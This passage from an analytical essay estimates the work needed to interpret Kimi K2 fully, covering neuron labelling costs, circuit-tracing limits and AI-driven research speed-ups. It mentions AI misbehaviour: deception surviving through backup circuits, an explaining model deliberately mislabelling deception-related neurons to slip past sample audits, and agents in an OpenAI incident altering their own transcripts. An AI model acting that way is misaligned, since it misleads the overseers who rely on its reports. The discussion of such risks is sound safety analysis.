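| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 trillion | 23,000 | 35,000 years |
| All | 1.1 quadrillion | 23 million | 35 million years |

A thousand AI systems working in parallel would reduce each of these times a thousandfold, but would not change the ratio between connections and neurons. The connections would still take longer than the neurons unless fewer than one pair in 23 million mattered, which would leave less than one connection per neuron. That seems far too few for a network that has to combine information.

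Nobody knows the real share, but there is some evidence that it is small. Tigges and colleagues found that a smaller model could do without the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in its chosen experts. If Kimi K2 could do without the same percentage of the neurons that process each token, the number of active pairs would fall from about 600 billion to under 4 billion, because keeping about one neuron in 13 leaves only about one pair in 164. But different tokens use different neurons, so the total over all possible text could still be enormous.

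Some connections also exist only by accident. In the earlier example of five features stored in two neurons, a later neuron that detects citations also receives 0.31 from Korean text, because the two arrows partly overlap. A list of connections would therefore include a useless one from Korean text to citations. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They think interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, and say that Anthropic studied single prompts largely to avoid them.

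Discarding the weak connections would not solve this, because useful and accidental ones can be equally strong. Olah and colleagues tried to separate them in very small networks. In one experiment, they stored 100 features in 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starts. The useful connections were clearly positive in both runs, while the accidental ones varied independently between runs. This is a good test, but repeating it on Kimi K2 would mean training a second trillion-parameter model and working out which parts of the two models correspond.

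A more direct test is to remove one connection at a time and measure whether the model's predictions get worse. A large model would need a test for every pair of features. Anthropic had transcoders with tens of millions of features in 2025 and worried that it would eventually need billions. A billion features form about 10¹⁸ pairs, counting each direction separately. Olah and colleagues therefore looked for signs that a connection matters that take little compute to measure, such as how often it has an effect. In small networks, some of these signs picked out the most important connections fairly well, but the researchers describe the work as very preliminary.

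The problem remains even if neurons are as readable as Cammarata thinks. Kimi K2's neurons all write to a list of 7,168 numbers, which has room for at most 7,168 patterns with no overlap between them. With 47.3 million neurons, nearly every pair must overlap a little. If the patterns pointed in random directions, a typical overlap would be about 1/√7,168, or 1.2% of a perfect match. One overlap of that size would hardly matter, but 10,000 of them with random signs would typically add up to 1.2 perfect matches, or to about 120 if they all pushed in the same direction.

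Whether researchers can ignore accidental connections depends on their goal. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore them when looking for the strategies a model has learned, though they aren't fully convinced. One hypothesis is that accidental connections help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Anyone trying to rule out hidden problems would have to include accidental connections.

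### The part that attention plays

The original version of circuit tracing explained how attention moves information between words, but not how it selects which words to take information from. It held the attention patterns fixed, so its graphs could show that information about "Maria" reached the word "she" later in the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Maria" rather than another word. In many tasks that selection is the interesting part. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, selecting the option to copy is harder than copying it.

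*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap four months after the original method appeared. An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing that token's list with the current token's list. If each list is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. For example, a head might give "Maria" a high score because a feature for pronouns on "she" matches a feature for women's names on "Maria". Kamath and colleagues add this information about feature pairs to the graphs.

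The extra detail makes the graphs much bigger. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier token. Kimi K2 computes a score for each pair in each of its 3,904 attention heads, or about 5 million scores. If each token has 100 active features at a given layer, each score is a sum of 10,000 terms, so there are about 50 billion terms in total. Nearly all of them are probably negligible, but software has to find the ones that aren't. A 100,000-token prompt, which is not unusual for an AI agent, would have about 20 trillion scores and 10,000 times as many terms.

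### Backups and small effects

Testing a circuit by switching off its parts works less well when the rest of the model changes in response, as it often does. The 2022 explanation that involved more than two dozen attention heads concerned sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some heads copied the right name to the output. When researchers disabled them, other heads that had been doing little took over much of the copying, an effect called self-repair.

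Self-repair can make an important part look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and backup heads add 2 points when it is disabled. A researcher who disables the head sees a drop of only 1 point. Disabling parts in combination would reveal the backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A circuit with 100 parts requires 100 tests to disable each part alone, 4,950 to disable every pair, and 161,700 to disable every group of three.

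Backup circuits also make safety claims harder to establish. If auditors disable a circuit for deception, the model may seem honest in the next test but still have another way to deceive. The auditors would have to look for backups before concluding that they had removed the problem.

A model can also spread a fact over many parts that each contribute a little. In the worst case, a fact would depend on thousands of tiny contributions with nothing in common. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several readable paths at once, which suggests that the worst case is not how they usually store facts.

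An experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), found the same kind of spreading across features. Researchers had another Claude model read 160,000 short passages and pick out those about a given topic. The feature labelled with that topic was usually inactive on those passages. For example, the feature for brain science was inactive throughout a passage about why nerve fibres don't grow through scar tissue. Other features responded to parts of the topic, such as text close to the word "brain". Someone who relied on the label might not realise that the model was using its knowledge of neuroscience through features with other names.

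### Olah's five hurdles

Chris Olah listed many of these difficulties in July 2024, a year after saying that superposition was mainly an engineering problem. By 2024 he thought the field had made a lot of progress on it, and he named five further hurdles.

| Hurdle | The problem | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Autoencoders find only some of a model's features | Open for features; a list of neurons is complete, but rare knowledge may lie in combinations |
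| Cross-layer superposition | A model can spread one feature over several layers | Partly solved by transcoders whose features write to many layers |
| Attention superposition | Several heads can share a job, and one head can have several | Partly solved, for one prompt at a time |
| Interference weights | Accidental connections hide the useful ones | Open; tests mainly on very small networks |
| Zooming out | Explaining many small parts doesn't explain the whole | Open |

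Olah was still optimistic, partly because the hurdles mostly did not block one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time. Superposition, by contrast, had held up almost everything else. If each hurdle took two years, five teams working in parallel could clear all five in two years, while a single team taking them in order would need ten. Olah called the step after that, understanding the network itself, the final challenge. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

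Olah's "dark matter" worry concerns the first hurdle. Anthropic had trained an autoencoder that found 13 million features, including some for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the autoencoder found, or 1.3 billion. Multiplying the 30 million features that Amodei later cited by 100 would give 3 billion.

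These extra features would be hard to find because they are rare. If a feature is active once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder has to process about 100 billion tokens to get 100 examples of it. Olah thought that most features might be so rare that researchers could never find them without a far more efficient method. Like dark matter, they would be observable only indirectly, through their effects.

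Studying neurons instead of features changes this problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers can list every neuron in Kimi K2, so no part is missing. But if no neuron stands for a particular coffee shop, the model must represent it with a combination of neurons, perhaps for coffee, San Francisco and certain street names. There are far too many possible combinations to list. Researchers might still work out what a combination means when they see it, just as people can understand a new sentence if they know the words. One of the main objections from Cammarata's critics is that models may not combine neurons in such an orderly way.

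### Models trained with few connections

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by training models to have few connections. In November 2025, Leo Gao's team published results for small language models whose training forced most parameters to be exactly zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

The resulting circuits were small enough to explain completely. One of them closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening mark and its kind. Later, an attention head finds that mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they instead removed the circuit's few connections.

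On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for the same capability. The team also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Kimi K2 has about one trillion parameters, 100,000 times as many as a model with 10 million.

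No company is likely to pay 100 times as much to train its main model. Gao's team has tried a cheaper method, training a sparse model alongside an existing one and linking the two so that researchers can study a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the original. The preliminary results were promising. If this worked on large models, it would help researchers understand the connections, as sparse autoencoders were supposed to help them understand the parts. It would also have the same weakness, since researchers would be studying a copy and would have to show that the original works the same way.

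### Hilton's 0.01% and the jigsaw puzzle

It isn't clear what Jacob Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% is a percentage of. *Media Monitor* doesn't include a calculation, but says Hilton was arguing that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

How much work it would take to explain 0.01% of Kimi K2 depends heavily on the unit. If the unit is neurons, 0.01% is about 4,700, and AI agents can already label more than that. If it is pairs of neurons, 0.01% is 110 billion. A fully explained circuit of 100 neurons covers at most 4,950 pairs, so researchers would need to explain about 22 million separate circuits. But if only one pair in a million matters, they would need to explain only 22. Hilton could be right or wrong by a wide margin, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many connections matter.

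Cammarata replies to this kind of pessimism that understanding compounds, as in a crossword or a jigsaw puzzle. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. A researcher who looks for "deception" in a network of unlabelled neurons has to guess which neurons are involved. If most of the network were labelled, each neuron's neighbours would narrow down the possibilities, and "deception" might turn out to be several different mechanisms.

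Cammarata's best example is the improved version of InceptionV1, which he calls the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. However, it has only a few million parameters, and feeling that you understand a network doesn't mean you can predict what it will do. A stronger test would be to use the explanations to predict which new photographs the network will get wrong before running it on them.

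The jigsaw comparison also assumes that the pieces already placed are in the right position. If 5% of labels are wrong and a neuron has 20 important neighbours, the chance that all 20 labels are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Wrong labels could mislead the AI agents about the next neuron. The agents might notice the conflict and correct the mistake, or they might choose a new label that fits the wrong ones.

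An experiment could test whether explaining some neurons makes others easier to explain. Researchers could choose 1,000 neurons at random and have AI agents explain them with labels for none, half or nearly all of the neighbouring neurons. They would then compare how accurate the explanations were and how much computing power each one took. A fourth group of agents, given shuffled labels, would show whether the agents were using the information in the labels. If Cammarata is right, explanations should become more accurate and require less computing power as the share of labelled neighbours rises.

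That would answer the question only for labels. To test the same idea on computations, researchers could give the agents a new prompt and ask them to predict, using only the catalogue, which neurons the answer depends on and what would happen if those neurons were changed. Hilton's pessimism would look justified if these predictions were still poor after the agents had labelled 90% of the neurons. If the predictions improved faster than the share of labelled neurons grew, an estimate based on today's few hours per prompt would be much too long.

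## How much work is needed and how much AI can do

Ho's upper guess for the size of the whole field in 2025 is 150 people. If they all did nothing but trace prompts, at about 12 hours per satisfying explanation, they would explain 25,000 answers a year. A popular chatbot gives far more answers than that in a day, so any estimate of a short timeline has to assume that AI will do most of the work. Software can already record a model's activations overnight, and language models can write labels in bulk. It is much less clear whether AI can speed up research on unsolved problems, such as how all the parts of a large model work together.

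### Recording a model's activations

In February 2026, Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 Thinking's activations at one layer while the model processed 3 billion tokens, roughly half as many as English Wikipedia contains. For a small model, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful sparse autoencoder. Larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions between them, so researchers need more text to see examples of each.

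Speed was the main obstacle. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of a naive approach, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. Goodfire's engineers instead modified software used to serve a model to many people at once. They also fed the model finished text, because a model can read the tokens of a text in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time. A machine with eight GPUs, the chips that run most large models, then processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the job takes 60 hours on one machine or six hours on ten. That is about 480 GPU-hours, or around $1,400 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

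The recording took up about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. Each token's list of 7,168 numbers needs 14,336 bytes at two bytes per number, so compression saved about a quarter. Recording all 61 layers instead of one would take 61 times as much space, or about 2,000 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $40,000 a month. The computing cost would rise much less, because the model runs every layer anyway. But each machine would have to save more than 9 gigabytes a second, which could slow it down.

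Goodfire recorded the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, which an autoencoder takes as input. Labelling neurons requires the neurons' own values, which are far more numerous. Each token passes through 18,432 neurons in each of 60 layers, producing 1.1 million values, or 2.2 megabytes. For 3 billion tokens, that is 6,600 terabytes. Software can avoid storing all of it by keeping a running list of each neuron pole's 100 strongest activations and where in the text they occurred. At 12 bytes per entry, the lists for all 94.6 million poles would take up about 114 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

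Rarely active neurons need more text. Each token goes to 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, so the average expert sees one token in 48, or about 63 million of the 3 billion. A neuron active on one in a million of those would provide about 60 examples, but a neuron active on one in 100 million might provide none. Reading 100 billion tokens instead would take the same ten machines about eight days. Recording would therefore add days or weeks to an estimate.

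Analyzing the recordings can take much more computation. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, the networks used in circuit tracing, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for leading models. Researchers who work directly with neurons don't have to train these networks.

### How one model explains another

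Most automated labelling systems still follow the procedure of OpenAI's 2023 project, in which a language model describes a neuron and then uses the description to predict the neuron's activations. The description is scored on how closely these predictions match the actual activations.

Newer systems use the score to improve the description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among several AI agents. One lists everything the passages might have in common, another splits the list into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions. A fourth takes a description from each group and uses earlier versions' scores to rewrite it so that it predicts the neuron's activations better.

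The rewriting helped in every layer that Liu and colleagues tested, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In an early layer of Llama 3.1, for example, the average correlation between predicted and real activations rose from 0.45 to 0.51. The gains were all between roughly 0.05 and 0.10, and in a test on 20 neurons they levelled off after about five rounds. Even the best layer averaged only 0.66, so running the same loop for longer probably wouldn't produce accurate descriptions of most neurons, though using better models to write the descriptions might.

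The agents found about five groups of meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1, but only two or three in the other models. Cammarata found one main job for most neuron poles in a different model. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, since the first agent keeps every plausible cue by design, while a person looking for a common theme tends to merge them. Keeping them separate also takes more computing, because refining five descriptions takes about five times as much as refining one.

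A rough calculation suggests that Liu and colleagues' method would be affordable, although they warn that the extra computing may make it impractical for very large models or for labelling every neuron. If the AI reads 200 passages of 100 tokens in each round, half to write the description and half to test it, and costs $1 per million tokens, one round costs 2 cents.

For comparison, Goodfire sells an AI agent called Silico that designs and runs whole interpretability experiments. It costs $1,000 a month, which pays for five to ten experiments a week, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Goodfire co-founder Dan Balsam. That works out at $23 to $46 per experiment.

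| Work on each neuron pole | Cost per pole | Cost for Kimi K2's 94.6 million poles |
|---|---|---|
| One description, tested once | $0.02 | $1.9 million |
| Five rounds of revision | $0.10 | $9.5 million |
| Five rounds for each of five meanings | $0.50 | $47 million |
| One Silico experiment | $23 to $46 | $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion |

The last row shows how quickly costs rise when an agent does more than write a label, though nobody would run a separate experiment on every pole. Balsam also says Goodfire isn't making much money on individual subscriptions, so the price may not be far above what the experiments cost to run.

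The extra work can be worth it for an important neuron. In one case, language models consistently said that someone who'd had four drinks should drive home because everyone else had had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron whose value rose too little as the number of drinks increased. Raising the neuron's value corrected the answer without side effects. A label such as "number of drinks" would have been accurate but wouldn't have revealed the problem.

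### Why labels can look better than they are

If a system keeps rewriting a description until it scores well, the final score will partly reflect luck. Suppose it writes five equally good descriptions, and random error shifts each score by about 0.05. The highest score will then be about 0.06 too high. Liu and colleagues score descriptions on held-out text, but the agent that rewrites them receives those scores and can adapt to that text. The improvement they report is similar in size to the 0.06 error, so the safest test would score the final description on text not used in the revisions.

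An agent can also get the right answer without learning anything from the model's internals, because it can learn a lot by prompting the model and reading its answers. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which tools for reading activations gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. These tools included the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Someone who grades only the conclusion may therefore credit the agent with understanding a mechanism it never examined. A test that asks an agent to rediscover a published circuit has a similar weakness, because the agent may have read the paper during training.

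People can catch some of these errors by checking a sample. Barez and colleagues suggest having experts review a fixed share, such as 5%, without telling them which explanations the software has already flagged. For Kimi K2's poles, that is 4.7 million labels, which would take 79 person-years to check at two minutes each. Checking about 9,600 random labels would take about 320 hours and give the overall error rate to within one percentage point, however many labels there are. But a sample that small could easily miss a few wrong labels on the neurons that matter most.

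This is a serious limitation if people don't trust the explaining model. If it deliberately mislabelled 100 neurons involved in deception, a random sample of 10,000 labels would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Deliberate mislabelling is plausible, since the agents in OpenAI's July incident altered some of their own transcripts. Silico runs only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of its users depend on an AI whose internals they can't inspect.

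Researchers could have models from different developers label each neuron and investigate where the labels disagree. They could also change a neuron's value and measure the effect with ordinary software, which doesn't require trusting an AI. Barez and colleagues suggest adding features with known meanings, and others built to fool the labelling system, to see how often the system mislabels them. These precautions would add to the cost. For example, using three explaining models would triple the $9.5 million for five rounds of revision. The precautions would work less well if all the models had learned the same mistakes from similar training data, or if one generation's errors influenced how developers trained the next.

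### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A method for labelling already exists. For problems that still lack a method, a forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research. The best evidence on that comes from companies' studies of their own work on AI models, but none of it directly measures how much AI speeds up interpretability research.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8.

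METR considered the estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The result also depends on the data used. METR got a speed-up of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

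Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they needn't contradict its own estimate. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes

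0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

times as long, so the company moves only twice as fast. The work that AI doesn't speed up soon takes most of the time.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the lab's AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the evidence. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's input. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant.

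The Google and Anthropic results are closer than they seem. A 30% increase matches the lower end of METR's range, and Google's data may have been too noisy to distinguish such an increase from no change. By the end of November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models or using a looser standard than the safety report's.

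OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents could finish research tasks by themselves. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. At a 46% success rate, an agent would complete a project of ten two-to-four-hour tasks without help only about once in 2,400 attempts, if its failures were independent, so people remain closely involved.

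Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. Goodfire needed that kind of code to record Kimi K2 Thinking's activations quickly. Agents are improving fast, so this obstacle may not last long.

### Why interpretability may speed up less

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, in which an AI can check whether it has succeeded. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, so an agent can try hundreds of versions and keep the best. METR warned that its measure might exaggerate real progress because the tasks it uses are easy to check.

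Some interpretability research works this way too, because software can score a label or a circuit. But researchers don't agree on what results would show that they understand a model. Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge autoencoders and circuits by different standards, which makes it hard to compare improvements. An agent could raise any of these scores without improving anyone's understanding of the whole model.

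Even careful explanations that pass the available tests can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that had learned group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. Researchers published an explanation of the networks' method in 2023. In 2024 another team argued that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete. AI might have done this work in a week instead of two years, but the work would still have depended on some reason to doubt the first explanation.

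Choosing what to study is also hard to score. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' choices between pairs of research proposals. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, but estimates that other researchers would still choose differently about 23% of the time. An AI trained on such choices would learn which proposals researchers like, which may not be the ones that turn out best. Running the experiments and comparing the results would be a better test, but it takes much longer and requires agreement on which results count as progress.

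Time saved can also overstate what AI contributes. METR (2026) surveyed AI users and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work. If AI makes a minor task very quick, people may do much more of it than they previously thought worthwhile. An interpretability team might use AI to label ten times as many neurons and learn little from the extra labels.

Balsam thinks interpretability suits AI agents unusually well, because it consists largely of forming hypotheses and testing them on a system too complex for anyone to understand all at once. He says Goodfire's own research speed changed after it began using Silico. This is plausible, but Balsam is selling the product. He also says research judgement was one of the main things Goodfire's researchers had to build into Silico's instructions by hand, which suggests that general-purpose agents still lacked some of it.

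The speed-up greatly affects any forecast. If the remaining research would take ten years at the 2025 pace, a constant speed-up of 1.3 would reduce that to 7.7 years, and a constant speed-up of 3 to 3.3 years. If the speed-up started at 2 and doubled every year, the research would take two and a half years. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further AI progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. For interpretability, it seems safer to assume the lower speed-ups wherever researchers still have to decide what would count as an answer.

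### People and money

Interpretability is still a small field, but money is less scarce than it was. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026. At an assumed $1 million a year per researcher, including computing, that would pay for 150 people for a year, about as many as Ho's estimate for the whole field in 2025. Alternatively, it would pay for the most expensive labelling procedure in the table above three times over.

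Large AI companies can spend much more on each researcher. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026. If 150 interpretability researchers each used that much on 250 working days a year, the total would be $90 million a year, compared with $1.8 million for a Silico subscription for each of them. A forecast that assumes AI will do most of the research should therefore also assume spending closer to OpenAI's level.

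OpenAI has moved people towards safety and alignment work. The time its researchers spent on this work rose by 77% from January to September 2026, and much of the growth came after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The category covers much more than interpretability, so time spent on interpretability may have grown by more or less than 77%. Experienced interpretability researchers are also in demand for commercial work. Goodfire has seven-figure contracts with businesses, and its researchers have to divide their time between those customers and open scientific questions.

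People still have to check what the agents find, however much money is spent. Balsam compares a Silico user to a lead scientist with a hundred graduate students. If checking each result takes half an hour, one person can check 80 a week, about as many as 8 to 16 subscriptions produce. With more subscriptions than that, the user would have to bring in more people, trust another AI's checks, or leave results unread.

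### Starting again with each new model

By the time researchers finish explaining one model, companies may have replaced it several times. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. How much work researchers would have to repeat depends on how much carries over to the next model.

Methods carry over fairly well between similar models. Balsam says that Goodfire has repeated one of its methods, predictive data debugging, on Kimi K3 and on GLM, another large open model. The method runs training examples through a model to see which concepts they would reinforce. Some general findings carry over too. According to Balsam, practically every language model arranges emotions in a wheel by pleasantness and intensity, much as psychologists do. Researchers can look for such a pattern in a new model instead of having to discover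 it.

Labels for individual neurons are harder to reuse. Kimi K3 has more than five times as many neurons as Kimi K2, in a different number of layers, so neuron 500 in layer 20 of one has no particular connection to the same-numbered neuron in the other. Software could run the same text through both models and look for neurons that behave alike. With 1,000 activations for each neuron, comparing all 12 quadrillion pairs would take one AI chip about 17 hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Researchers could then test each old label on the matching neuron in Kimi K3, which takes less work than writing a label from scratch. The comparison would also show how many neurons in Kimi K3 have a counterpart in Kimi K2.

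Many more labels should carry over when a company trains an existing model further. Balsam thinks that most of a model's knowledge comes from its initial training on text, and that later training mainly makes some existing behaviours more likely. If so, most labels for Kimi K2 should also be accurate for Kimi K2 Thinking. An agent could check this by scoring the old labels on the newer model's activations.

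To keep up with new releases, researchers have to finish the part that doesn't carry over before the next model arrives:

time to explain one model × share that doesn't carry over ≤ time between models

If explaining a model takes two years and a new one arrives every six months, researchers can keep up only if at least 75% of the work carries over from one model to the next. If AI cuts the two years to six months, they can keep up even if nothing carries over. The new models may also be larger, which would increase both the share of work that has to carry over and the time needed with AI.

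Changing a model's design can affect the methods for studying it as well as the labels. In a mixture-of-experts model, altering an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers use, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers then can't easily tell whether the altered activation changed the answer directly or by sending the token to different experts. Each layer of Kimi K2 has about 11 quadrillion ways to choose 8 experts from 384, so researchers can't test every route. Diffusion language models would require bigger changes to the methods. They fill in several tokens at once and revise the text over many steps, so a method that explains how a model chose its next token doesn't directly apply.

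Researchers can also keep working on an older model. According to The Cognitive Revolution, they are still making new discoveries in Llama 3.3 70B, which came out in 2024. Explaining all of Kimi K2 would cost much more, and someone would have to be willing to pay for it after newer models had replaced Kimi K2.

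## A worked estimate and why its range is wide

Before paying to explain all of Kimi K2, a funder would want to know how long the work would take. A simple formula shows what the answer depends on:

time = time to find a method + (parts × hours per part × allowance for connections and checking) ÷ (hours worked per year × speed-up from AI)

The worked estimate is an illustration rather than a forecast, because some of its values are guesses. It is still useful for seeing which assumptions a short or a long estimate requires.

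### The terms of the formula

The time to find a method is how long researchers need to develop a procedure that works. It is zero for labelling neurons, because such procedures already exist, but unknown for explaining a model's computations.

The model has 47.3 million parts if the parts are neurons, or from 28 million to 12.1 billion if they are features. *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists the same dimensions for the later version of the model, so these counts apply to it too.

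The hours per part are the time a person would need without AI. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for reading a few dozen passages that activate a neuron and writing a label. An easy neuron might take two minutes, and one whose passages seem unrelated might take an hour.

The allowance multiplies this time to cover everything beyond the first label. If a second person spends two minutes checking each ten-minute label, the allowance is 1.2. Explaining the connections between neurons can raise the allowance much further. If one pair of neurons in a million matters, there are about 23 connections to explain for every neuron. If each connection takes as long to explain as a neuron, the allowance is 24. If one pair in 1,000 matters, the allowance is about 23,000.

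An allowance of 24 per neuron may be too low. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 100 neurons for a single behaviour. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, or about 50 per neuron. Many of those pairs probably don't matter, but a neuron can take part in many behaviours. On the other hand, their software traces circuits automatically, so a connection might take less time to explain than a neuron.

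The hours worked per year are the total for everyone on the project. Ho's upper guess of 150 researchers for the whole field in 2025 comes to 300,000 hours a year, at 2,000 hours per person. The speed-up is how many times faster those people work with AI than without it. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, but for routine labelling it can be in the hundreds.

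### Labelling every neuron by hand

At ten minutes each, labelling the neurons would take

47.3 million × 10 minutes ÷ 60 = 7.9 million hours,

or about 3,900 person-years. A team of 150 people would need 26 years, or 52 if they labelled each neuron's two poles separately. At an assumed $60 an hour, each label would cost $10 and the whole job $473 million.

Inspecting the neurons by hand is possible in principle, but nobody is likely to do it. OpenAI automated the job in 2023 because manual inspection was already impractical for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

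### Labelling every neuron by machine

At 10 cents to $1 per neuron, machine labelling would cost about $5 million to $47 million. The $1 price matches the most thorough labelling procedure priced earlier, which costs 50 cents for each of a neuron's two poles.

The job could take weeks. If an AI model costs $1 per million tokens, 10 cents per neuron pays for reading 100,000 tokens for each one, or 4.7 trillion tokens in total. If the explaining model matched the 14,000 tokens a second that Goodfire reached on an eight-GPU machine, about 140 such machines could finish in four weeks. At $1 per neuron, finishing in the same time would take about 1,400 machines. Four weeks is about 340 times faster than the 26 years the 150 people would need by hand.

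*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) released descriptions of every neuron in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A model of the same size wrote the descriptions cheaply, and they scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests. Kimi K2 has about 100 times as many neurons as that Llama model.

The improvement is large since 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. But OpenAI's method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain, so a price based on small models could be too low for Kimi K2.

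AI is also getting cheaper. According to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, in August 2026 a given level of AI ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Another year at that rate would cut the $47 million job to $1.6 million. But CatalystNeuro expects people to buy more AI as prices fall, so a labelling team might keep its budget and revise each description more often, which would improve the labels without reducing the total cost.

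### Explaining the computations

Nobody can estimate in the same way how long it would take to explain the model's computations. The second half of the formula is easy to calculate, though, if we assume that a method exists. With an allowance of 24, the work would take 189 million hours, or about 630 years for 150 people. If AI could explain connections as fast as it labels neurons, the team would work 340 times faster and finish in 1.9 years. With an allowance of 23,000, the same team would need about 1,800 years even with AI.

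The time to find a method is harder to estimate, because researchers don't know what the method would look like or how to test whether it had worked. History offers only rough comparisons. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that people used steam engines for a long time before they understood the mechanics behind them. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712, and physicists worked out the main laws of thermodynamics around 1850, nearly 140 years later. This shows that a technology can be useful for generations before anyone has a theory of it, but it is weak evidence for a long wait here, because interpretability researchers have far better tools and can rerun an experiment in seconds.

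It is also possible that no usable method exists, which would make the time infinite. Even a small chance of this makes the average time infinite too, so an average is useless here. A forecaster can still give the chance of success by a certain date. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no method exists and, if one does, researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. The chance that they find it within ten years is

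0.7 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 46%.

If ten years pass without success, the chance that no method exists rises from 30% to 55%. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how failure can support Bengio's view without ever proving it.

### How the uncertainties multiply

Once a method exists, five factors determine how long the work takes: the number of parts, the hours per part, the allowance, the hours worked per year and the speed-up. Suppose researchers are 90% confident that each factor lies within a tenfold range, but can't narrow it further. For the hours worked per year, the range might be about 95,000 to 950,000.

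If all five factors were at their worst values at once, the work would take 100,000 times as long as if all five were at their best. That is very unlikely if the factors are independent, because some errors will partly cancel. For errors that follow a bell curve on a scale where each step is a multiplication by ten, the widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined width = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 steps

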